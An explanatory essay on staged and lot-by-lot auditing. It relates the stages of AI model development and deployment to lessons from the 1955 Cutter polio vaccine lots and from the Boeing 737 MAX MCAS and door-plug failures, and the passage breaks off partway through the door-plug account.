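# Staged and Batch-Level Audits of AI Development and Deployment

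## What a staged audit is and how an AI model is produced

A staged audit is an independent check of a product and its maker at several points during production and use, instead of once at the end. At some points, work can't continue until an inspector consents, and at others the inspector may just watch. Regulators of aircraft, vaccines and nuclear reactors have worked this way for decades. With large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, most of the checking happens on the finished model shortly before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) calls this the dominant practice in machine learning. The way to find out whether earlier inspection would catch faults that such a check misses is to examine particular failures. That requires some vocabulary, most of it from ordinary product safety, and a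 rough understanding of how a developer makes a model.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation tests what a model does or can do. For example, a tester might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous chemistry and count the correct answers and the refusals. The results measure the model's behavior and abilities, but they don't establish whether the developer kept its promises or followed a sensible procedure.

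*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Evaluations can be part of the evidence for an audit. Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for skill at cyberattacks and found no serious danger. An evaluator would run cyberattack tests, while an auditor would also check whether the developer released the version it tested, whether anyone left out an unwelcome result, and who decided to release the model.

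Auditors need to be independent of the people whose work they check, but not always of the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors, who work for the developer but report directly to its board. Outside auditors have less reason to soften their findings, but they usually have far less access.

Certification is a formal statement at the end of such a process. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the organisation that publishes most international standards, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates itself. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, quotes a caution in ISO's vocabulary that such a statement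 is not in itself a legal guarantee. The value of a certificate therefore depends mainly on the requirements behind it and the evidence the certifier saw. Many audits end with a list of findings and recommendations instead of a certificate.

### Three ways to approve a gas cooker

Approval can apply to a design, a factory or a particular quantity of goods, and approval of gas cookers can involve all three. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2016/426 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) covers cookers, boilers and other appliances that burn gas. It requires a manufacturer who makes them in series to get the design approved and to choose one of four kinds of check on production.

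Type approval, which the regulation calls "type-examination", is approval of the design. A notified body, an organisation officially authorised to assess products, studies the drawings, calculations, risk analysis and test reports, and examines a specimen cooker that represents the planned production. If the design meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate valid for at most ten years. The manufacturer must report any modification that may affect the cooker's conformity with the safety requirements, and each such modification needs its own approval, which is added to the certificate. The notified body must also follow the state of the art, in case a design that was acceptable when it issued the certificate no longer is. Type approval doesn't protect the buyer of the ten-thousandth cooker if a worker seated its valve badly, because the fault is in neither the design nor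 the specimen.

Production approval covers the factory's ability to keep making the same cooker. Under the regulation's rules on quality assurance, the notified body visits the premises and assesses the manufacturer's quality system, including its written procedures, its tests before, during and after manufacture, its calibration of instruments and the qualifications of its staff. After approval, the notified body must audit the system at least once every two years, and it may also visit unannounced and test products on the spot. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any intended change to the system, and the notified body decides whether its approval still holds.

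A manufacturer can instead submit the cookers themselves, either one by one or in batches. A batch, or lot, is a quantity that a factory made under the same conditions and that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. The inspector draws a random sample and tests every cooker in it. The sampling plan must satisfy two conditions:

- a lot in which somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the cookers are faulty has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance;
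- a lot in which somewhere between 5 and 10 per cent are faulty has only a 5 per cent chance.

One suitable plan is to test 80 cookers and accept the lot if no more than two fail. If the true share of faulty cookers is 1 per cent, the lot passes about 95 times in 100. At 8 per cent, it passes about 4 times in 100. Acceptance is therefore probabilistic, and even a good lot may contain a few faulty cookers. The method also depends on the cookers in a lot being alike, since otherwise the inspector can learn little about the rest from the 80 tested.

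Type approval alone is not enough for AI, because developers keep altering the models they sell, sometimes without changing the name. Copying a model is copying a file, and a correct copy has no manufacturing defects. The nearest thing to a batch is a release, an update, a delivery of training data or a particular way of running the model for users.

### From raw data to a running service

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring and updating the system in use. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. For auditing, it helps to treat internal use and public release as separate stages, which gives seven.

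Developers first collect training data, an immense number of examples taken largely from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful or private material, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. Contract workers do some of this by hand. Developers also increasingly add synthetic data, which is generated by other software.

Pretraining comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but lacks much of the behaviour users expect from a product.

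Developers train that conduct into the model during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards some and penalises others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so by the final evaluation they have probably already tested it several times and changed it in response.

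The developer's own staff may start using the model well before the public does, for instance to write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about this stage, and in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues judged that existing outside checks largely did not cover its risks. A model can do damage from inside a company if, for example, an employee misuses it or it takes harmful actions on the company's systems.

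Release is mostly a decision, in which the developer weighs the test results, the safeguards and the commercial schedule. The developer can release the model either as a service that customers use over the internet or as a file of weights that anyone may download.

Customers use a model through a larger system, which includes standing instructions (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and often a router that sends each request to one of several models. In 2025, for example, GPT-5 was a model and ChatGPT was the system around it. A change to the instructions, filters, tools, or router can change how the product behaves even when the model's weights stay the same.

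Developers then update the system by studying complaints and usage figures, fine-tuning the model again, connecting it to databases of recent facts, or adjusting the surrounding software. They rarely repeat pretraining because it is so expensive, so a fault in the pretraining data can persist through many updates.

### The traces each stage leaves

Gomez and colleagues pair the phases of a model's life with evidence that an auditor could examine and a sample check for each kind. Brundage and colleagues list the things that a company could open to an auditor, from the weights to casual conversations with employees. Set against the seven stages, the evidence looks roughly like this:

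| Stage | Record or object | A check that an auditor could make |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Records of where data came from; logs of what filters removed | Trace a worrying output back to its source; confirm that the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints; change logs for code and settings; records of computing use | Look for undocumented changes; compare declared computing with logged computing |
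| Post-training | Further checkpoints; training documents; interim test results | Compare the model before and after a training step; see whether the developer dealt with problems that its own tests had flagged |
| Internal use | Access lists; system logs; incident reports; staff interviews | Establish who used the unreleased model, and for what |
| Release | Final weights; evaluation results; raw reports of deliberate attacks on the model; minutes and approval messages | Confirm by a cryptographic fingerprint that the released weights are the tested ones; look for unresolved objections |
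| Serving | System prompts, filters and routing rules; logs of user traffic | Compare the running configuration with the tested one; study attacks that the safeguards blocked |
| Updates | Change records; incident reports; user complaints | Check whether an incident led to a real correction |

This evidence varies in quality. An auditor who has a checkpoint can run new tests on it a year later, whereas minutes are only someone's account of a meeting. Logs exist only if the developer kept them, and even an auditor who receives well-organized records has to consider whether any training runs are missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the central difficulty of the most demanding audits.

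Access to models is also uneven. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish "white-box" access, which covers the model's internals and training process, from "black-box" access, which is limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. A company's own teams typically have white-box access, independent researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access, and trusted outside auditors fall somewhere in between. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because weights are valuable and dangerous to lose, and each additional person with access creates another way for them to be stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only in "clean rooms", isolated computing environments that don't let auditors export anything.

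### What a single evaluation covers

A single model evaluation has four separate limits: it tests one version of a model, in one configuration, at one moment, and only for the behaviours that the testers thought of.

The version tested may be a checkpoint from before the last round of post-training. Its configuration may also differ from the public one, sometimes for good reason. Testers who want to know the most a model can do often ask for a copy without its usual refusals, whereas testers of the safeguards need the copy that customers get. A result for one copy doesn't carry over to the other. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

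The limit on behaviours is harder to fix because testers can write tests only for behaviours they have imagined, at least in outline. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the behaviours with the largest consequences appear only in use, once people adapt to the system, bring it tasks that nobody planned for and connect it to other software. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat an assessment of one part, such as the model in isolation, as if it settled the risk of the whole system and the organisation around it.

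Still, an evaluation has one large advantage over paperwork because it examines the model itself. A developer could keep exemplary records while building a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues rate checks on the model as the most direct source of evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. Checks on governance, such as who may stop a release, cost less and stay valid for longer, but reveal much less about what the model can do. A staged audit would therefore normally include evaluations, and the dispute is over how much the other stages add relative to their expense, delay and exposure of secrets.

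### Four questions for any failure

Aircraft and chatbots fail in very different ways. To compare them, one can put the same four questions to each failure.

1. What was the fault? This means the defect in the product or the process, as distinct from the harm that followed.
2. At which stage did it arise?
3. Where could someone first have seen it, and who had the access to do so?
4. Would testing the finished product have found it?

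Two imaginary cookers show why the second and third questions need separate answers. The first has a design fault, because the designer specified a valve too weak for the gas pressure. An engineer could have seen the fault in the drawings, and a pressure test on any finished cooker would have exposed it. The second cooker's design is sound, but a supplier delivered a bad lot of rubber seals. That fault arose at the supplier's plant, and the cooker factory could first have seen it by testing the seals on delivery. A test of finished cookers would have found it only if the sample included cookers with those seals and the seals leaked straight away rather than after two winters of use.

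It is fairer to answer the fourth question by considering only the tests that competent people were running at the time, or had good reason to run, because in hindsight it is easy to describe a test that would have caught almost any fault. Similarly, for the third question, a record that showed the fault matters little if no inspector had a reason to open it.

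## Polio vaccine in 1955: testing every lot before release

In April 1955 the United States licensed its first polio vaccine, and within two weeks some of it had given children polio. The dangerous lots came from Cutter Laboratories in Berkeley, California. Cutter had tested its vaccine and sold only lots that passed, and a government laboratory had checked the paperwork for every lot before allowing its sale, but these batch inspections failed to catch the dangerous lots.

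### Killing the virus

Jonas Salk's vaccine contains dead poliovirus, which can't cause disease but still prompts the body to make antibodies. Manufacturers grew each of the three types of the virus in monkey kidney cells, filtered the liquid and kept it warm with formaldehyde for six days or more. They then mixed the three types into one vaccine.

Salk believed that this process was almost enough by itself to make the vaccine safe. In 1956 three government statisticians, Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, re-examined his reasoning in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*. At the start, half a millionth of a millilitre might contain an infectious dose of virus. After two and a half days it took half a millilitre, about the limit of ordinary measurement. The decline looked like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Salk extended the line. For day six,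 this gave one infectious dose in 125 million millilitres, over four times the amount of vaccine that the charity behind the programme had ordered.

The prediction holds only if formaldehyde reaches all the virus equally well. If a tiny share of the particles sits inside scraps of cell tissue, the measurements from the first two and a half days look the same as they would otherwise, but then the curve flattens. Cornfield and colleagues worked through one example in which an infectious dose remains in every 50 ml however long the treatment lasts. They also examined 104 single-type batches from one manufacturer. Twelve had failed their first test for live virus after the treatment should have finished, but their early curves looked no different from those of batches that passed.

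Government investigators never established exactly what went wrong at Cutter, but later accounts point to filtration. Offit writes in *Companies Courts and Cutter Case* that Salk soon realised poor filtering had left cell debris in the vaccine, which shielded the virus from formaldehyde. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book on the episode, attributes the trouble partly to a switch to glass filters, which had seemed trivial at the time, and partly to the very virulent strain that manufacturers used for one of the three types. Production approval is meant to catch changes like the switch in filters.

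### From three laboratories to a file of papers

Testing had been much stricter a year earlier. For the 1954 field trial, each lot had to pass tests in the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control. The US Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that, of the first six lots the government laboratory tested, two failed there and another two failed the manufacturers' own tests. The trial's advisory committee delayed the trial for four weeks. It went ahead after ten more lots had passed and 7,500 children in the Pittsburgh area had received commercially made vaccine without apparent harm.

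According to City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce*, the trial also required manufacturers to report lots that failed and to make eleven good lots in a row. The government dropped both rules when it licensed the vaccine.

After the vaccine was licensed on 12 April 1955, the manufacturer did most of the testing. It sent the government samples of each lot and a "protocol", a detailed record of how it had made and tested the lot. Officials released most lots after reading the protocol. By 27 April they had released 40 lots, and the government laboratory had finished its own cell-culture tests on about half of them and monkey tests on only six.

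The success of the field trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. To reduce variation, the organisers had used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter had made trial lots that passed the tests, but the trial didn't use them, so it provided no evidence about how Cutter's vaccine affected children.

### The toll

On 25 April the Public Health Service heard of a paralysed child in Chicago who had received Cutter vaccine about a week before. Five more reports came from California the next day. The cases were suspicious because paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company alerted its distributors within an hour. On 7 May he recommended suspending all polio vaccination.

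*Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall) reported 204 cases linked to Cutter vaccine by late October, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Of the patients, 79 had received the vaccine, 105 were relatives of vaccinated children, and 20 had caught the disease in the wider community. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) put the total above 250. Offit reports that 200 people were severely and permanently paralyzed, 10 died, and 70,000 had mild polio. The last figure is so much larger because surveillance based on reported cases misses most mild infections.

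The harm varied widely between lots. One lot went to about 34,000 schoolchildren with no associated cases. Two others, both used in Idaho, together had 67 cases, about 152 per 100,000 injections. According to Time's *Cutter Verdict*, a news story on the government's August report, investigators blamed six of Cutter's 17 lots and admitted "fundamental weaknesses" in the official safety tests.

### How a clean sample can come from a bad lot

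A laboratory can't test all of a vaccine, because the test uses it up. Suppose that a lot contains *c* infectious units per millilitre and the tester takes a sample of *v* millilitres. On average the sample will contain *cv* units. To find the chance that it contains none, imagine dividing it into a huge number *N* of tiny droplets, each with a chance *cv*/*N* of holding a unit. The chance that every droplet is clean is (1 − *cv*/*N*)^*N*, and as the droplets get smaller this approaches

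exp(−*cv*).

Take a lot with one infectious unit per litre, so that *c* is 0.001:

| Sample | Average number of units in it | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ml | 0.06 | 94% |
| 500 ml | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,500 ml | 1.5 | 22% |

A dose was 1 ml, so at one unit of live virus per litre, about one child in a thousand would receive it. The 40 lots released that April averaged roughly 260 litres each. A lot of that size would contain about 260 contaminated doses, yet a laboratory that tested half a litre of it would find no live virus more often than not.

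The same reasoning works for anything that an inspector checks piece by piece. If a fraction *f* of the items is faulty and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one item in a hundred is faulty, 100 checks have a 63 per cent chance of finding a fault, and it takes about 300 checks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If one in a thousand is faulty, as in the vaccine example, 60 checks have about a 6 per cent chance, which matches the first row of the table.

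Inspectors usually find no failures and want to know how bad the lot could still be. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n*, the chance that *n* random tests all pass when the failure rate is *f*, equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives very nearly 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", if *n* random tests produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a limit that shrinks with more tests but never reaches zero.

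If none of the 7,500 Pittsburgh children came to harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harm at 3/7,500, or 40 cases per 100,000. Cutter's vaccine paralysed about 61 of the roughly 400,000 people who received it, or 15 per 100,000. Finding no harm among the Pittsburgh children therefore would not rule out a vaccine as dangerous as Cutter's.

The plan for gas cookers in the previous section accepts a lot even when one or two of the 80 tested cookers fail. The sample size and the number of failures allowed in such plans come from weighing the cost of testing against the cost of mistakes. Cornfield and colleagues thought that this approach did not work for vaccines because nobody can measure the price of a test and the paralysis of a child in the same units. They still had to tolerate some risk, since no amount of sampling could guarantee a vaccine free of live virus.

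The formula also makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because it assumes that the virus is spread evenly through the liquid and that a single unit always shows up in the test. If the units stick together in clumps of ten, there are only a tenth as many things to find, and a sample is much more likely to miss them. If each particle has only a probability *p* of starting visible growth, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−*pcv*). Cornfield and colleagues cited electron-microscope work that put *p* for poliovirus between 1/30 and 1/60. At 1/30, testing 1,500 ml finds no more than a perfect test of 50 ml would. A low *p* matters only if children are more sensitive to the virus than the cell cultures are, and in 1955 nobody knew whether they were. The Public Health Service admitted that it couldn't say how long a technician should watch a culture before calling it clean.

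### The lots that nobody reported

A small sample would have mattered less if officials had seen all the results. The protocols covered only the lots a manufacturer wanted to sell, not those it had thrown away. When the Public Health Service collected the full production histories in May 1955, it learned that live virus had turned up "not infrequently" after treatment that should have killed it. According to a newspaper report, *Production of Vaccine*, Surgeon General Leonard Scheele told a convention of doctors in June that manufacturers had reported only their good batches, so the government had no hint of trouble.

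Reviewing only the protocols of passing lots discarded a lot of information about whether a manufacturer could reliably kill the virus. Suppose every lot a manufacturer makes contains one unit of live virus per litre, and it tests 500 ml of each. About 39 per cent of the lots fail and are discarded, but the 61 per cent that pass are just as contaminated. An official who reads only the passing lots' protocols sees a perfect record and misses the failures that show the process is unreliable. The old rule requiring eleven good lots in a row would have exposed such a manufacturer almost at once, since its chance of passing eleven in a row is 0.61^11, or about 0.4 per cent.

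Cornfield and colleagues turned this into a general method. If a laboratory tests 4,500 ml of each lot and 20 lots in a row pass, one can be about 99 per cent confident that no more than 5 in every 100,000 ml of released vaccine contain live virus. This applies the rule of three at a stricter level of confidence, counting every millilitre tested across the 20 lots as a separate test. They also proved that the limit on average contamination still holds when some lots are worse than others, provided that the pass rate comes from a long series of lots. However, a run of good lots is weak evidence about a process that has since changed. In May 1955, two manufacturers with long unbroken records suddenly had trouble getting consistent results.

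Accounts differ on whether Cutter behaved badly. Publishers Weekly's *The Cutter Incident*, another review of Offit's book, reports that the company knew of a problem and didn't tell the regulator. The jury in a suit by two paralysed children's families found that Cutter had not been negligent, but awarded damages because the vaccine had caused the disease it was supposed to prevent. The California District Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). The government had not asked for records of failed lots, so Cutter's silence looks to me more like the result of a badly designed form than a deception.

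### What the government changed

Vaccination resumed under new rules within weeks. By 1956 a laboratory had to test 500 ml of each single-type batch, another 500 ml three days later, and then 1,500 ml of the combined vaccine. Monkey tests continued. The government also added a test of vaccine from the final containers, in case it had been contaminated during bottling. Officials had relied mostly on written reports, but they now received samples from every batch. According to Offit, Salk's observations about cell debris prompted a change in the federal manufacturing requirements.

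Other reforms concerned the factory. A new technical committee had to approve each lot. In a statement quoted by Cornfield and colleagues, the committee said it gave a plant's record of consistency as much weight as the negative tests on the lot in question. By July the government had assigned a scientist to each of the six manufacturers' plants. Officials deliberately put little weight on repeating the manufacturers' tests. Comparing vaccines with jet engines, the Public Health Service said that the maker must test the final product, but that this is "in no sense a substitute for the many tests conducted along the way".

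These measures delayed vaccination. By late August about 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, compared with a planned 20 million. A regulator who holds back a good lot also does harm, though the harm is much harder to see. In the areas of the 1954 trial, about 50 in every 100,000 children aged five to nine developed paralytic polio that year, and the vaccine prevented at least half of such cases. On those figures, leaving 100,000 children unvaccinated through a similar season would mean around 25 avoidable cases of paralysis.

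### Lot release today

The United States still checks many vaccines and other biological products lot by lot. *21 CFR Part 610* requires the manufacturer to finish testing each lot before releasing it. The Food and Drug Administration, which now oversees these checks, can demand samples and test records at any time. Under the regulation *Requests for samples and protocols; official release*, it can also notify a manufacturer that it must hold lots of a product until the agency officially releases them. Release then becomes a hold point, a step that needs an inspector's consent.

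The FDA doesn't retest everything. An FDA operating procedure says manufacturers of products subject to lot release must submit a protocol for each lot and "possibly samples". A testing plan for each product specifies when the agency will run its own tests. The FDA's *Lot Release* page gives a target of 30 business days for reviewing the data and running confirmatory tests. There is no legal deadline, and a manufacturer can ask for faster release during a shortage.

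The FDA can also relax lot release for a product with a good record. According to an FDA training talk, the approval letter sets the lot-release terms, but the agency may later move a product to "surveillance". Under an FDA notice from the early 1990s, consistent purity, potency and stability count in favour of an alternative to lot release, as do inspections that found the factory in compliance. For one type of product, the Code of Federal Regulations then requires a sample only every 90 days, although the agency can ask for more when it sees a need. This is close to what Cornfield and colleagues proposed, in that a manufacturer's history replaces some of the testing.

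In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC allows a member state to require samples from each batch of certain vaccines before sale. An official medicines control laboratory has 60 days to examine them. If one member state's authority has examined a batch and found that it conforms, the others can't demand a second examination.

### Better tests or a better process?

Between the new rules of May 1955 and the end of that year, the government released 37.5 million ml of vaccine without any known case of polio resulting from it. Cornfield and colleagues called the question of how much of this was due to testing "hopelessly confounded", because manufacturers had improved their processes in the same months.

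All five manufacturers worked under the same official requirements in the spring of 1955. In the month after injection, recipients of Cutter's vaccine developed polio at a rate of 17 per 100,000, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 for the other four manufacturers combined. Weak tests can't explain that gap, so something about Cutter's production probably does. The comparison is rough, though. *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a review from the vaccine alliance Gavi, notes that Offit found the filtration flaw at more than one company. The manufacturers may also have differed in how well they tested.

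There is also decent evidence that better final tests would have prevented most of the harm. After the outbreak, several laboratories retested 16 of the 17 Cutter lots. They tested somewhat less than six litres of vaccine in cell cultures, an average of under 400 ml per lot, and injected several hundred monkeys, some of them treated to make them more sensitive. All six lots linked to excess cases tested positive, as did two others. If a lot contained one infectious unit per litre, a 400 ml culture test would find virus only about a third of the time. The positive results in all six lots therefore suggest that they contained much more virus than that, or that the treated monkeys detected virus the cultures missed. Either way, competent testers could have found the virus before release with methods that were feasible in 1955. Because the same factory produced both harmless and dangerous lots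 within a short period, approving the factory alone would not have distinguished between them.

I would give process control more of the credit, because it reduces the amount of virus that a test has to find. But one lot from another manufacturer, Wyeth, does not fit either explanation well. After it was used in Maryland, several cases occurred among vaccinated children and their contacts, which Langmuir and colleagues thought were hard to attribute to coincidence. Government and outside laboratories tested the lot extensively in cell cultures and monkeys and never found live virus. It came under suspicion only because health departments were reporting cases together with the vaccine each child had received. The surveillance unit later tabulated every case by lot number, so that it could connect cases in different states to the same lot.

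## The Boeing 737 MAX: approving a design and approving each aircraft

After 1955, US officials judged each lot of polio vaccine partly by samples and partly by the factory's record. US aviation law separates these judgments more clearly, requiring one approval for the design, another for the factory and a third for each aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, failed in two different ways under this system. A badly designed flight-control function played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX because four bolts were missing from that particular aircraft.

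### Three certificates, and who checks the work

The type certificate and the production certificate are aviation's versions of type approval and production approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issues a type certificate when the manufacturer has shown, by analysis and by ground and flight tests, that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The holder of a production certificate must run a quality system with 15 required elements, such as control of suppliers and of parts that don't conform, and FAA inspectors audit that system. Finally, each aircraft is in effect treated as a separate batch and needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires it to match the approved design and be in a condition for safe operation.

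For the MAX, Boeing applied to amend the type certificate that the FAA had issued for the original 737 in 1967, instead of seeking a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of a design, and the parts those changes affect, meet the applicable rules, but it need not reassess the rest. After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the approval. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how they interacted with other systems and with the crew.

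The FAA also leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. A federal statute lets it delegate examinations, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private parties. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, including engineers on Boeing's payroll who made findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because a manufacturer's engineers usually know its aircraft best. The review team did not object to delegation itself, but it reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. Boeing's procedures also required them to try to settle a problem within the unit before taking it to the FAA's specialists.

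### How MCAS grew

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This made the nose tend to rise further when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. In a tight high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules require a smooth force. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

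The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and ordinary g-forces and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS still took its angle-of-attack reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. After the change, one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down during an ordinary climb.

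The new limit also made the pilots' reaction time more important. Boeing's analysis allowed four seconds for a crew to respond correctly to a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. A single activation would have stopped after a little over two seconds under the old limit, however slow the pilot was, but could continue for more than nine seconds under the new one. MCAS could then start again. On the first flight that crashed, it activated more than 20 times.

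The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which typically allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures, and pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming. Boeing had contrary evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic".

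### What the FAA knew, and why it did not look again

The fullest account of the dealings between Boeing and the FAA is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing denied hiding MCAS and said it had repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and had called it new. The committee's staff agreed that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence but objected to how Boeing had described it. Minutes from 2013 record that Boeing employees feared "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that the function was new, so they decided to present it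 to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system.

The international team, which had no partisan interest, reached a compatible conclusion from the technical files. It found the description of MCAS scattered over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. FAA specialists would not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how the function was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. So Boeing can be right that it told the FAA about MCAS even if the FAA didn't know the important details.

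Reviewers had several later chances to reopen the question but did not, for different reasons. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, so anyone reviewing those documents would have read about the milder version. Boeing gave the FAA its hazard analysis only when the aircraft was ready for official test flights, too late to influence the design. The FAA received only a summary, without the assumptions about pilots that Boeing had recorded in its internal papers.

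The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. By then Boeing's unit was responsible for 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

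Some people at Boeing asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one of the engineers who acted for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead the system. In June 2016, an adviser to the delegated engineers asked about faulty sensor readings, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. That month another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague thought it was not. Boeing did not pass these doubts on to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

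An FAA official agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had redesigned the system to be stronger. Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016, and about three hours later the company's chief technical pilot asked the official for permission to omit MCAS from the manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

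The fault arose in the design, and Boeing's engineers could have seen it by March 2016 at the latest. They could have compared the design with the safer version of MCAS that Boeing had installed on a military tanker, which used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the column. Testing the finished aircraft could also have exposed the fault, if testers had fed false sensor readings to ordinary airline crews who weren't expecting them. Factory inspection would not have found the fault, because every MAX matched its approved design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This judgment is counterfactual, but the tanker makes it plausible.

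### One aircraft without its bolts

In January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, lost a door plug at almost 15,000 feet while climbing away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused exit opening. Software played no part in the accident. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The plug's design had plenty of redundancy. Twelve stop fittings hold the plug against the cabin pressure, and it can come off only by first sliding upward past them. Four bolts prevent that, and either of the two lower ones would have been enough alone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, concluded that all four were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025) describes how the plug crept upward by fractions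 of an inch over about three months of flights until it came free.

The bolts were in place when the fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023 Boeing recorded five faulty rivets beside the plug. Contractors for Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had to replace them. One contractor signed off the job on 6 September, but a Boeing inspector noted the same day that someone had "just painted over" the rivets. To replace them, workers had to open the plug, which meant removing the bolts.

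Boeing's rules required a removal record before anyone disturbed a part that an inspector had already accepted. The record would have listed the steps for putting the door plug back and required an inspector to check the result. A log entry on 17 September mentioned this requirement, but by the next morning someone had opened the plug and nobody had created a record. The employee who usually did this job was on leave. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no door specialists were on shift. The NTSB never learned who opened or closed it.

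On 20 September a quality inspector approved the rivet job. She checked that the steps on file were signed but did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. The best evidence of the plug's condition was a photograph that employees had exchanged the evening before while discussing the cabin interior. It showed the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

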